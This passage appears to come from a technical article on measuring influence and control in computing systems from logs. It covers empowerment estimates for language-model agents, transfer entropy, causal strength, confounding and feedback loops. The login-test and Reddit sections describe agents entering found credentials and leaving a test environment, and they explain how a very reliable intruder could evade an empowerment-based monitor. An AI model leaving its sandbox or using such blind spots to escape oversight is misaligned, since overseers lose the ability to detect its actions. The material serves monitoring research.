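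Song and colleagues checked the estimates on two puzzles small enough to calculate the true values directly. In one, an agent moves around a grid that contains boxes, and in the other it solves the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between three rods. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means that both put the states in the same order. When the researchers reworded the descriptions at random, EELMA stayed accurate on the grid, but its average estimate on the Tower of Hanoi fell to 0.025 bits, compared with a true value of 0.295.

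They then tested four models released in 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites where agents carry out realistic tasks. On three of the four sites, models with higher empowerment estimates tended to earn higher rewards for finishing tasks quickly, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no relationship. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though the best of five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached 0.16.

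In τ-bench, where agents serve customers by calling software tools, the researchers compared three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. On airline tasks, estimated empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward.

Better agents scored higher even though reliable choices lower the maximum possible score. This is probably because the agents had many different tasks, and EELMA doesn't use the task in its calculation. A capable agent on the same page will click different links for different tasks, and each click is a good predictor of where it will end up. A deployed agent with one standing instruction would show much less of this variety, so its score could be low even if its control were excellent.

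### The login test

Song and colleagues also tested the estimator in a setting closer to monitoring. They removed the automatic login from WebArena's shop-administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before it could do its assigned work. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in during 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 of its runs. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs.

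EELMA's average estimate was 0.268 bits when the working version of GPT-4o typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. Most of the evidence came from passwords, where the difference was clear; for usernames, it was not statistically significant. The true quantity can't be negative, so the estimates for invalid entries were too low by at least 0.094 bits on average, about a quarter of the gap between the two groups. Even so, EELMA identified the moment when an agent gained access to much more of the site, without prior information that logins matter.

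However, the result depends on the agent sometimes getting it wrong. An action's score compares what follows it with what usually follows from the same state. Suppose that valid and invalid passwords lead to entirely different outcomes. If half of all attempts are valid, each valid one scores 1 bit. If 99 in 100 are valid, each valid one scores about 0.01 bits, because access usually follows, and each invalid one scores about 6.6 bits. A very reliable intruder could therefore score almost nothing at the login page, unless the analyst compared its runs with those of other agents.

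### High scores without success

On the retail tasks in τ-bench, the ranking of the three Qwen models was reversed. All three completed only 3 to 7 per cent of tasks. The smaller models made many different invalid tool calls, and each led to its own kind of error, so the actions carried a great deal of information about what the agent would see next. The definition of effective empowerment counts this as influence, so the problem doesn't lie only in the estimator. A better estimator would still give a high score to an agent that reliably produced many different errors.

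A broken script in a production system that sends malformed requests to dozens of services will receive dozens of distinctive replies, which could give it high effective empowerment. An analyst who ranked components by this measure might investigate the script before an agent that was quietly and consistently changing access permissions.

The other striking failure came from WebArena's copy of Reddit. Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly there, yet its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3, which earned more reward. In 43 of its 106 runs, the model left the test site for outside pages. It went to the real Reddit 130 times and to Reddit's help site 41 times. These pages increased the variety of places its actions could lead, which raised its estimated empowerment. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking", though they also say the model often confused the copy with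 the real site.

An overseer would want to know that a model had left its test environment, so the high score wasn't entirely misleading for monitoring. But GPT-4o had an even higher estimate on the same site, and it earned the most reward of the four models. Someone with only the scores couldn't have told which model was doing its job well and which had left the test environment without looking at the addresses the models visited.

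Tasks on the shopping site often required reasoning about prices. Song and colleagues suggest that the result there was flat because the models could already reach the right pages but drew the wrong conclusions from them. More influence over the site would not have helped.

### Several agents at once

All these calculations concern one agent, but the autoscaler and the operations agent in a cluster may act within seconds of each other. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend empowerment to such cases by treating every other agent's actions as interference. In the simplest version, with one action and one noisy reading, an agent's capacity is

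½ log₂(1 + signal / noise),

where signal is the strength of its own effect on the reading and noise is the strength of everything else. An agent with signal 15 and noise 1 has 2 bits. If a neighbour's activity adds 4 to the noise, it has only 1 bit, although nothing about the agent has changed.

Each agent's best way of acting now depends on what the others do. Shah and colleagues solve this with *iterative water-filling*. The agents take turns, each dividing a limited budget of effort among its possible actions and giving more to those whose effects stand out most clearly from the noise. They repeat this until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing its division.

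Two simulations tested the method with agents that acted to increase their own empowerment. In one, two pendulums joined by an elastic cord each tried to control their own angle. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum usually swung upright and stayed there, holding the weaker one back through the cord. With motors of similar strength, both could stand upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum did. In the other simulation, a flock of 125 agents split into two streams moving in opposite directions, rather than settling on one direction as it normally would. The split preserved more of each agent's control over its own heading.

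Shah and colleagues gave these agents empowerment as their goal, so the experiments show what that goal can produce in a group, but not how to infer a goal from behaviour. An observer who saw two opposing streams in an unfamiliar system would have to consider many other explanations, including a simple traffic rule. The extension is still useful for reading scores, because it shows that a component's empowerment can halve when a neighbour becomes busy. An analyst who sees such a drop should check what else was running before concluding that the component itself has changed.

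### What a high score justifies

High empowerment is a good reason to protect a component. Whoever or whatever takes over a router with eight backends can do more with it than with a heater switch, so engineers should limit who can change the router's rule. The score isn't evidence that the router is trying to do anything.

High effective empowerment gives an analyst a reason to read the log more closely around a particular moment. In the login test, that moment would be when an agent enters a password. The analyst would then need to find out whether the agent had permission and what it did with the access, because an agent following instructions and one using stolen credentials could have the same score. Song and colleagues likewise propose the measure for preliminary screening and write that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

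A controller that always responds to the same state in the same way has zero effective empowerment, so a low score isn't a reason to stop examining a component. Analysts who use effective empowerment to decide what to examine should also include any components they already know contain feedback loops, regardless of score.

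## Can causal influence be measured from logs?

When a log omits traffic, an autoscaler's measured effective empowerment can be a full bit for an effect it doesn't have. Neuroscientists and climate scientists face the same problem because they can seldom experiment on the systems they record, and they have proposed several measures of influence. Transfer entropy, the popular one, measures prediction rather than causation. Others measure causation but require information that a log may not contain.

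### Predicting beyond a component's own past

Suppose two servers each run a clean-up job every second minute, one in odd minutes and the other in even minutes. Anyone who knows which server is busy knows that the other is quiet, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit, although neither affects the other. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced *transfer entropy* to separate information that two systems really exchange from information they share through a common history. It measures how much the past of one series helps to predict the next value of another, for someone who already knows the second series' own past. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives the simplest version, which looks back one step:

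T(Y→X) = H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Yₜ),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Each server's last state already settles its next one, so both terms are zero and the transfer entropy is zero too.

Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy has a direction. For example, a script might toss a fair coin every minute and, on heads, start a backup that keeps a disk busy for the next minute. The disk's past doesn't help predict whether it will be busy, but the script's last toss determines it, so the transfer entropy from script to disk is 1 bit. The transfer entropy from disk to script is zero, because nothing predicts the next toss.

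Schreiber applied the measure to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with apnoea and found more transfer from heart to breath than the reverse. But he noted that both could be responding to an external trigger. An analyst can account for a known trigger only if someone recorded it.

### Two servers that copy each other

Now suppose that the log shows two servers taking turns, where 1 means active and 0 means standby.

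| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Server B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes two mechanisms that would produce this record. Either each server copies the other's last state, or each server reverses its own last state and ignores its neighbour. Transfer entropy is zero in both cases because a server's own past perfectly predicts its next state. Yet when the servers copy each other, each one completely determines the other's next state.

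An engineer could tell the mechanisms apart by forcing server B to 0 in minute 3. If the servers copy each other, server A will be 0 in minute 4. If each reverses itself, server A will still be 1. No calculation on the undisturbed log could distinguish the mechanisms, since the log is identical in both cases.

Ay and Polani propose *information flow*, a measure that uses the probability of an outcome when someone sets the sender instead of when someone observes it. Information flow is 1 bit for the servers that copy each other and zero for those that don't.

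The gap also appears in larger systems. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared transfer entropy with information flow in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each update from their own state and their neighbours' states. Information flow from each cell to the one on its right averaged 0.523 bits, while transfer entropy averaged only 0.080 bits. Much of the row repeated a regular pattern, so each cell's past already predicted its next state even though its neighbours were influencing it. Lizier and Prokopenko regard both figures as correct because the measures capture different things. Transfer entropy is suited to forecasting a component, but deciding whether to switch off its neighbour requires the information flow.

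### Influence that no single source carries

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, object that transfer entropy can also misattribute influence. Their first example works like a script that tosses a fair coin every minute and, on heads, switches a feature flag from off to on or from on to off. The transfer entropy from script to flag is 1 bit. But neither the tosses nor the flag's past is enough to predict the flag's next state, because the tosses determine only whether the flag changes. The bit comes from both together, and transfer entropy attributes all of it to the script.

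In their second example, the measure is zero. Suppose a checker raises an alarm whenever two copies of a database disagree, and each copy's answer is a fair coin toss. Knowing one copy's answer still leaves a 50% chance of an alarm, so the transfer entropy from each copy to the alarm is zero. An analyst who scored every pair of components separately would find no influence on the alarm, though the two copies together determine it completely.

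If the analyst conditions on the other copy's answer, each copy scores 1 bit, so together they appear to have 2 bits of influence on an alarm that has only 1 bit of uncertainty. James and colleagues explain that conditioning on a variable removes the information the two sources share but adds the information they carry only in combination, so it doesn't subtract that variable's influence. They suspect that measures based on intervention, including information flow, have the same problem, because a score for a pair of components can't represent a relationship among three.

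### Cutting an arrow

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, start from a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. They treat the arrow as a wire and ask how much would change if someone cut it. The receiver still needs an input, so they feed it a random draw from the sender's overall distribution, independent of everything else. The other arrows stay as they were. They then measure how far the joint distribution of all the variables has moved, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are the same. The result is the arrow's *causal strength*:

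C(X→Y) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(y | x, z) / Σ p(y | x′, z) p(x′) ].

Here X is the sender, Y is the receiver, and z represents the receiver's other direct causes. The inner sum runs over the values x′ that the independent draw might take.

Take a router that tosses a fair coin to choose 0 or 1, and a backend that copies the choice into its own state.

| Router | Backend | Probability before the cut | Probability after the cut |
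|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Only the two rows that occurred before the cut contribute, and each contributes ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or half a bit, so the causal strength is 1 bit. The arrows between the two servers that copy each other also have a causal strength of 1 bit each, although their transfer entropy was zero.

The draw comes from the sender's overall distribution even when the sender normally responds to circumstances. Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with a vaccine that elderly people request more often, though it frequently fails for them. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection is like handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or intention. Causal strength measures how much this random allocation would change the pattern of infections.

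Suppose a main server sends a signal every second, and a standby takes over if the signals stop. If they have never stopped, the causal strength of the arrow between the servers is zero, because cutting it replaces each signal with a random draw from past signals, which is just another signal. Janzing and colleagues chose to measure the influence of changes that actually occur, partly because data on rare inputs are sparse. Empowerment, by contrast, would count the main server's option to stop sending signals.

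The score can also miss an influence that is the same every time. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (Shao, Logothetis and Besserve, 2022) applies transfer entropy and a time-varying form of causal strength to linear models of brain activity. Adding an identical push to the sender at the same moment in every trial left both measures unchanged, however large the push was. An agent that adds fifty servers after every release might likewise score no higher than one that adds five. The paper corrects this by using the sender's activity from a quiet period before the event as the substitute input for the cut arrow.

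### Adjusting for load

To calculate causal strength, an analyst has to know how the receiver would respond to each input in each circumstance. A log contains only the inputs that the system produced, and those inputs usually depended on the circumstances.

A scheduler might, for example, group requests into small or large batches, using large ones mostly in heavy traffic because they get through more work. This invented log covers 1,000 minutes and counts those with slow responses.

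| | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 40 of 400 slow (10%) | 5 of 100 slow (5%) |
| Heavy traffic | 60 of 100 slow (60%) | 200 of 400 slow (50%) |
| All minutes | 100 of 500 slow (20%) | 205 of 500 slow (41%) |

Large batches reduce the risk of slow responses within each kind of traffic. They appear to double it in the bottom row because traffic is a confounder, as it was for the autoscaler.

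The repair is to compare like with like and then average over the traffic that the cluster really had:

p(y | set x) = Σ p(y | x, u) p(u),

where u is the traffic level. Half the minutes were light and half heavy, so small batches all the time would give 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 per cent slow minutes, and large batches 27.5 per cent. The scores in bits change too. The mutual information between batch size and slowness is 0.038 bits, but the causal strength, calculated from the same table, is only 0.007. Neither number reveals that large batches help, since bits carry no sign.

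Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, found a similar reversal in data from the Bing search engine. Users clicked the second ad on 7.5 per cent of pages where the top ad looked very clickable, and on 6.2 per cent of other pages. When the researchers split the pages by how clickable the second ad looked, the difference reversed in both groups. The rates were 4.8 against 5.1 per cent where the second ad looked less clickable, and 15.6 against 18.1 per cent where it looked more clickable. The likely explanation was that people searching for something to buy click more on every ad. Bottou and colleagues warned that an unknown confounder might reverse the conclusion again.

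The scheduler's log could omit a variable that affects both batch size and response time, such as prompt length. Suppose that in heavy traffic batch size makes no difference, and that responses are slow in 40 per cent of minutes with short prompts and 80 per cent of minutes with long ones. Suppose also that the scheduler prefers large batches for short prompts, so that 300 of its 400 large-batch minutes had short prompts but only 50 of its 100 small-batch minutes did. Large batches would then have 120 + 80 = 200 slow minutes and small batches 20 + 40 = 60, as in the table. If nobody logged prompt length, large batches would still appear to reduce the share of slow minutes by ten percentage points after adjusting for traffic, even though they had no effect.

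This is why *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems* (Runge, 2016) treats "causal" findings from observed series as relative to the variables in the analysis. Doing without a model of the system doesn't avoid the problem. Yuan and Shou point out in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* that "model-free" tests of causality also rest on assumptions, some of them hidden in the details of the algorithm.

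Recording more variables helps only if the analyst uses them correctly. The adjustment requires the traffic level from before the scheduler's choice. Queue length a minute later is partly a result of that choice, so adjusting for it could remove some of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

The system must also have tried the alternatives. If the scheduler had always used large batches in heavy traffic, the table would have an empty cell, and more data from the same scheduler wouldn't fill it. Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues (2021) give the example of a system that decides how long to wait for an unresponsive machine. If it never waits more than three minutes, its log can't be used to evaluate a policy of waiting four minutes or more. Reliable automation leaves many such gaps. The thermostat's log, for example, has no cases of heating a warm room.

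### Learning from logged coin tosses

A scheduler can fill these gaps by making some of its choices at random. Suppose the scheduler that produced the counts in the table used a weighted coin, choosing large batches with probability 0.2 in light traffic and 0.8 in heavy traffic, and logged the probability each time. Prompt length could no longer distort the comparison, because only traffic and the coin influenced the choice.

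The analyst can then estimate what another policy would have done by weighting each entry:

estimate = average of [ outcome × new probability of the action / logged probability ].

To evaluate "always use large batches", every small-batch minute gets a weight of zero. A large-batch minute counts 1/0.2 = 5 times in light traffic, where such minutes were rare, and 1/0.8 = 1.25 times in heavy traffic. The weighted total of slow minutes is 5 × 5 + 200 × 1.25 = 275 out of 1,000, or 27.5 per cent. This matches the earlier figure without assuming that traffic was the only confounder. If the scheduler had also used prompt length to set the coin's weighting, the method would still work without a record of prompt length, as long as the log recorded the probability the scheduler used.

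Bottou and colleagues tried this on live traffic. An ad needs a minimum score to appear above Bing's search results. For each page, they multiplied that minimum by a random number that averaged 1 and usually fell between 0.52 and 1.74. From 22 million pages collected over five weeks, they estimated how the system would have performed with higher or lower minimums. The estimates closely matched results from separate traffic in which they had lowered the minimum by about 18 per cent. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent ads per page but had no statistically significant effect on clicks or revenue.

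Many computing systems already randomize decisions in ways that suit causal measurement. *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems*, by Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues, observes that cloud systems do this constantly, for example when balancing load, and proposes using the existing records to evaluate new policies without deploying them. Changes of policy can also provide variation. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) describes a proposal to estimate how likely each policy was to be in force at a given time, and to recover the missing probabilities from that.

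The logged probabilities have to be right, and an analyst can partly check them by counting actions. If the logged probability of an action is 0.2 in each of 10,000 entries, the action should appear about 2,000 times. *Ad-load Balancing via Off-policy Learning in a Content Marketplace* (2023) reports a test of this kind that found no significant discrepancy.

Very small probabilities can let a handful of unusual minutes dominate the estimate, because an action with a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of up to 1,000. Bottou and colleagues discard the entries with the largest weights and calculate how far the omission could have shifted the result. If that margin is wide, engineers need to randomise more broadly, since more data of the same kind won't help much. They can also choose the probabilities in advance. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) works out which action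 probabilities would make later estimates most accurate, and acknowledges that the randomised choices affect users in the meantime.

The Bing experiment also treated each page as a separate trial whose outcome didn't affect the next. Bottou and colleagues call this the *isolation assumption* and recommend checking it continually. It's riskier for a scheduler, because a slow batch leaves a longer queue for the next minute. Weighting single minutes would then capture the immediate effect of a choice but miss much of the effect of permanently changing the policy.

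Language-model agents usually pick their words at random from probabilities the model computes, so a system could in principle log how likely each action was. But once an agent has written out its reasons for restarting a server, it will almost certainly restart it. The probability of any other action may then be close to zero, and the log will contain little information about what else could have happened.

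### The same strength with and without an aim

Even with perfect randomisation and unlimited data, an analyst would learn only the size of an effect. In a hypothetical cluster, traffic surges at random in half of all minutes, and a component can start a spare server or leave it off. Load is on target when the spare runs during a surge or stays off at other times. Otherwise, load is too high or too low.

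One version of the component is a controller that monitors the load, starts the spare within seconds when a surge begins to push load up, and stops it when load begins to fall. Measured over whole minutes, its action always matches the traffic and keeps load on target. The other version tosses a fair coin every minute.

Cutting the arrow from the component to the load has the same result in both versions. The load receives a random on or off that is independent of the traffic, so it is on target half the time. Before the cut, the traffic and the action together determine whether the load is on target, so the outcome observed in any minute has probability 1 given both. The cut lowers that probability to 1/2. The causal strength is therefore log₂ 2 = 1 bit for both the controller and the coin, the same as for the coin-flipping router and its backend.

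| Component | Causal strength | Information flow with traffic set | Minutes on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| Controller | 1 bit | 0 | 100% |

Information flow distinguishes goal-directed control from infrastructural leverage, but it gives control the lower score. Once someone has set the traffic, the controller will take only one action, so its information flow is zero. Janzing and colleagues use almost the same arrangement to argue against information flow, since the controller's causal arrow clearly matters to the outcome. Transfer entropy from the controller to the load is also zero because the load never leaves its target, which is an extreme case of feedback suppressing correlations.

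Janzing and colleagues designed their measure of causal strength to ignore how the sender gets its value, except where the causes of that value also act directly on the receiver. This is sensible for measuring an effect, but the controller and the coin differ in how their actions are produced.

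## Why does good control hide itself in correlations?

A quick way to look for influence in a large log is to check which columns rise and fall together. The *correlation coefficient* measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the plotted values of two variables lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when they show no straight-line trend. These five invented hourly readings describe a cluster whose autoscaler has a target load of 60 per cent and whose servers can each handle 100 requests a second.

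| Hour | Requests per second | Servers | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 8 | 60% |
| 2 | 610 | 10 | 61% |
| 3 | 720 | 12 | 60% |
| 4 | 960 | 16 | 60% |
| 5 | 590 | 10 | 59% |

The number of servers correlates at 0.999 with traffic and zero with load, and traffic correlates at only 0.04 with load. Yet traffic and the number of servers together completely determine load. The traffic in hour 4 would have needed 120 per cent of the capacity of eight servers. The autoscaler prevented this overload by adding servers, which also left load almost uncorrelated with traffic.

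### The faithfulness assumption

*Causal discovery* is the attempt to work out from data which variables affect which. Many of its methods assume *faithfulness*, which *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) defines as the assumption that causal links imply statistical dependence. Kennaway's slogan for this is "no causation without correlation".

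The PC algorithm, a classic method of causal discovery, starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes the links where it finds no dependence. Methods of this type typically rely on faithfulness, as Blom and Mooij (2021) explain in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*. Given many more readings like the five above, the algorithm would probably delete the links from traffic and servers to load. It would keep the link between traffic and servers, even though this autoscaler reads only the load.

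Engineers already have tools built on such methods. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice System based on Causal Inference* (2024) describes programs that build a causal graph from a system's metrics and search it for the origin of a failure. One of them, RCD, uses a variant of the PC algorithm. Some of the missing links may reappear during a failure, because an autoscaler that has reached its maximum number of servers can no longer offset traffic. A graph built from metrics recorded during normal operation could still lack those links.

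The usual defence of faithfulness is that causal effects are very unlikely to cancel exactly. Suppose X affects Y directly with strength a, and also through Z, with strength b from X to Z and c from Z to Y. If X has a variance of 1, the covariance of X and Y (their correlation before rescaling) is a + bc. This is zero only if the two routes cancel exactly, which has probability zero when the strengths are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) reply in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* that the sum can still be too small for a finite data set to distinguish from zero.

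Mazaheri and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the strengths of real pathways are often far from random. Evolution and engineers produce pathways that offset other pathways, so cancellation is very likely in practice. In their example, one gene directly affects the activity of another, but a third gene compensates and keeps that activity stable.

### Kennaway's simulated controller

Kennaway simulated a controller simple enough to show where the correlations come from. It obeys two equations:

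dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

P is the controlled variable, R its reference value, O the controller's output and D the disturbance. In the first equation, the output changes at a rate proportional to the error, so it keeps changing for as long as an error remains. Engineers call this an *integrating* controller. In the second equation, the controlled variable is the sum of the output and the disturbance.

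Kennaway set the gain k to 100 and held R at zero. The disturbance varied smoothly and randomly over about a second, while the controller needed only about a hundredth of a second to correct an error. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds gave these correlations.

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
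| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 in runs of this length as indistinguishable from zero. The only strong correlation is therefore between the disturbance and the output, even though the disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable, which is hardly correlated with either.

The zero between output and controlled variable is no accident of the settings. With R at zero, P equals −(1/k) dO/dt, so over a run of length T,

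average of O × P = −(O²_end − O²_start) / 2kT.

The output stays within bounds, so this average shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, whatever the gain. The other two correlations depend on how well the controller works. The disturbance's standard deviation was 23.2 times that of the controlled variable. Since D = P − O, and P and O are uncorrelated, the correlation of D with P is 1/23.2 = 0.043, and its correlation with O is −√(1 − 0.043²) = −0.999. A controller twice as good would reduce the 0.043 to about 0.02. A much longer run could distinguish a correlation that small from zero, but the correlation between output and controlled variable would still shrink toward zero.

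When Kennaway let the reference vary as well, its correlation with the controlled variable was 0.998. The output had a correlation of 0.717 with the reference and −0.718 with the disturbance. The output responds directly only to the error, yet its correlation with the error was −0.002.

### What slow sampling erases

Two variables can be uncorrelated and still closely related. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) therefore separates faithfulness, which concerns any kind of dependence, from a version that concerns only correlation, and shows that neither implies the other. In Kennaway's controller, the error sets the output's rate of change. An analyst with readings every millisecond could plot this rate against the controlled variable and get a straight line.

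With a reading every ten seconds, the line would disappear. The change in output between two readings depends on all the errors in between, and a single logged value of P is almost useless for estimating their total. Kennaway demonstrated this effect with a capacitor, an electrical component whose current is proportional to the rate of change of its voltage. The voltage varied randomly, and its values a second or more apart were unrelated. Closely spaced readings of voltage and current traced visible curves, but readings more than a second apart formed a shapeless cloud with essentially no mutual information. The controller's output and error have the same mathematical relationship as the capacitor's voltage and current, so slow sampling should have the same result. The correlation of −0.999 would survive because output and disturbance mirror each other at every instant, so a slow log would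 still show the misleading correlation without the evidence of how it arose.

Slow sampling also makes ordinary delayed effects harder to detect. In a model of brain signals, Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, found that the measured influence decays exponentially once the gap between samples exceeds the delay. Thinning the data can still help when a test looks back over too few readings. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, simulated one signal that affected another about 50 readings later. When their Granger test, a relative of transfer entropy, looked back over only five readings, it worked best after they had thinned the data enough for the delay to fit within those five. An analyst who doesn't know the delay can't choose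 the thinning in advance.

An autoscaler that checks load every 15 seconds may correct a surge within a minute. If the monitoring system stores only five-minute averages, traffic and servers will appear to rise together while load stays flat. Several causal graphs could fit these averages equally well, a problem that Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming*.

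### A thermostat that regression can read

*Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (Shalizi, 2021) gives a more hopeful example. Every morning a householder measures the outside temperature X and adjusts the heating and cooling. C is the number of degrees by which the system cools the house, negative when it heats, and Y is the temperature inside:

C = a + bX + e₁

Y = X − C + e₂

Here e₁ covers mistakes in reading the thermometer and setting the system, and e₂ covers random fluctuations indoors. Both average zero and have no connection with each other or the weather. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

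Y = (1 − b)X − a − e₁ + e₂.

To keep the average indoor temperature at y₀ in any weather, the householder needs b = 1 and a = −y₀. Then

Y = y₀ − e₁ + e₂,

and the outside temperature has dropped out. It directly affects the temperature inside, but the correlation between them is zero.

*Regression* on both X and C estimates the effect of each while holding the other fixed, and here both estimates are correct. Suppose the target is 20 degrees and indoor fluctuations are negligible. On two mornings it is 5 degrees outside, which calls for 15 degrees of heating, but on the second the householder sets 16 by mistake. The house reaches 20 degrees on the first morning and 21 on the second, so an extra degree of heating warms the house by one degree. On a third morning it is 6 degrees outside, but the householder misreads the thermometer and sets 15, as on the first morning. The house reaches 21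 degrees, so an extra degree outside also warms it by one degree. With enough mornings, the regression gives +1 for outside temperature and −1 for cooling, since heating counts as negative cooling.

The method depends on the mistakes, because if e₁ were always zero, each outside temperature would occur with only one setting, and no calculation could separate their effects. If the mistakes were a tenth as large, the analyst would need a hundred times as many mornings for the same precision.

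Shalizi adds that a slightly miscalibrated system, with b = 0.999, doesn't cancel exactly, so everything works as usual. That is true in principle, but if outdoor temperatures typically vary by 10 degrees and indoor errors by 1 degree, the correlation would be only 0.01. Distinguishing that from zero would take nearly 40,000 mornings, more than a century, which is the difficulty Soares and colleagues describe.

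### Where regression stops working

The householder's system is feedforward: it responds to the weather without checking the indoor temperature. Kennaway's controller uses feedback, so it counteracts anything that moves the controlled variable, including unrecorded influences. If an analyst could record the whole disturbance, regression would work there too, because P = O + D exactly. In another of Kennaway's simulations, a tenth of the disturbance's variance went unrecorded. From the correlations in that run, one can calculate that regressing P on the output and the recorded disturbance would estimate the output's effect at about 0.02, when the true effect is 1.

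When the recorded disturbance is the same, the output differs mainly because it is offsetting the unrecorded disturbance. That disturbance almost cancels the extra output, so P barely moves. No matching disturbance offsets the householder's mistakes, so they do move P.

Control engineers know this bias well. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh, 2026) removes it by adding a known random signal to the controller's output. The signal serves the same purpose as the logged coin tosses of a randomised scheduler. The analyst doesn't need to know the controller's rule, but some controllers leave the signal so weak that the analyst needs far more data.

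Kennaway claims that no method that requires faithfulness applies to control systems, and that weakening the assumptions won't make causal analysis work on non-experimental data from these systems. This is convincing when the analyst has only a coarse log of a feedback loop, with the disturbances unrecorded, and knows nothing else about the system. The claim is too strong if the analyst has a complete record of the disturbances, or readings fast enough to catch the controller's corrections. Blom and Mooij take a middle position in their study of systems in which a variable responds briefly to a lasting change and then returns to its old value. They show that discovery algorithms can draw causal arrows the wrong way once such systems have settled, but they also give conditions for detecting this kind of response from experimental data and background knowledge.

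Shalizi asks readers, as an exercise, to discuss feedback as a persistent way of violating faithfulness, and he doesn't defend faithfulness in general. The thermostat's cancellation is fragile because the householder must get b exactly right. A feedback loop reaches the offsetting output by itself, without a formula for the weather, and works with a wide range of gains. Defending faithfulness by saying that cancellation would be a coincidence therefore has some force against the thermostat example but none against feedback. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for causal discovery in time series, tests methods on violations of faithfulness in which one path offsets another, as in the thermostat example, so a good score wouldn't show that a method can handle a feedback loop.

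### Flat columns in a log

An analyst who ranked components by their correlation with load would rank the autoscaler from the opening table last. Discarding columns that barely vary would make matters worse by removing the load column too. *Control and Correlation*, on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, describes a driver who holds a car at 35 miles an hour on hilly roads. The slope, accelerator and brake vary together, while the speed stays steady and looks unrelated to them.

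It is more useful to search for an action that mirrors a disturbance while a variable they both affect stays nearly constant. In the table, the number of servers doubles with traffic while load stays between 59 and 61 per cent. Kennaway recommends looking for this pattern in experiments. Extending the search to passive logs has not been tested, so it is best used for choosing which components to examine.

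The pattern appears only if the disturbance changes slowly enough for the controller to offset it. When Kennaway used a controller that took a second to respond and disturbances that changed within a tenth of a second, the output was also uncorrelated with the disturbance. An autoscaler that faces bursts of a few seconds may likewise show no mirroring, even if it handles the daily rise in traffic well.

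A variable that stays flat while a system's actions track a disturbance does not prove control, because the disturbance may never have affected that variable. Suppose a script starts one extra worker for every 100 requests a second, while the load on a separate billing database stays at 40 per cent all day. If the database serves only a fixed schedule of internal jobs, neither user traffic nor the workers affect it. Its load would be just as steady without the script, even though the pattern might suggest that the script is protecting it.

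The log can sometimes show whether traffic affects load. It evidently does if load rises with traffic after the autoscaler has reached its maximum number of servers. Even then, a gateway that turns away excess requests might have been keeping load steady earlier in the day. A feedforward rule that sets the number of servers from a traffic count would also produce the same three columns. If a hardware fault slowed the servers without changing the traffic, a feedback controller would add servers to correct the load, but the feedforward rule would not. If the log contains no such fault, engineers may have to create a disturbance themselves.

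## How is disturbance rejection tested?

The most direct way to find out whether something is controlling a variable is to disturb the variable and see what opposes the change. *Do it yourself* (Runkel, 2003) describes how two people can try this with two rubber bands knotted together. One person pulls on one band, and the other pulls on the second band to keep the knot over a dot. Whenever the first person's finger moves, the second person's finger moves to match, and the knot stays almost still.

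Psychologists who apply control theory to behaviour use a more careful version, the *test for the controlled variable*. Powers (1978) used it in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* to find out what people were controlling on a screen. The test requires only a variable that someone can disturb and measure, so it should also work on parts of a computing system. The computing examples below are invented.

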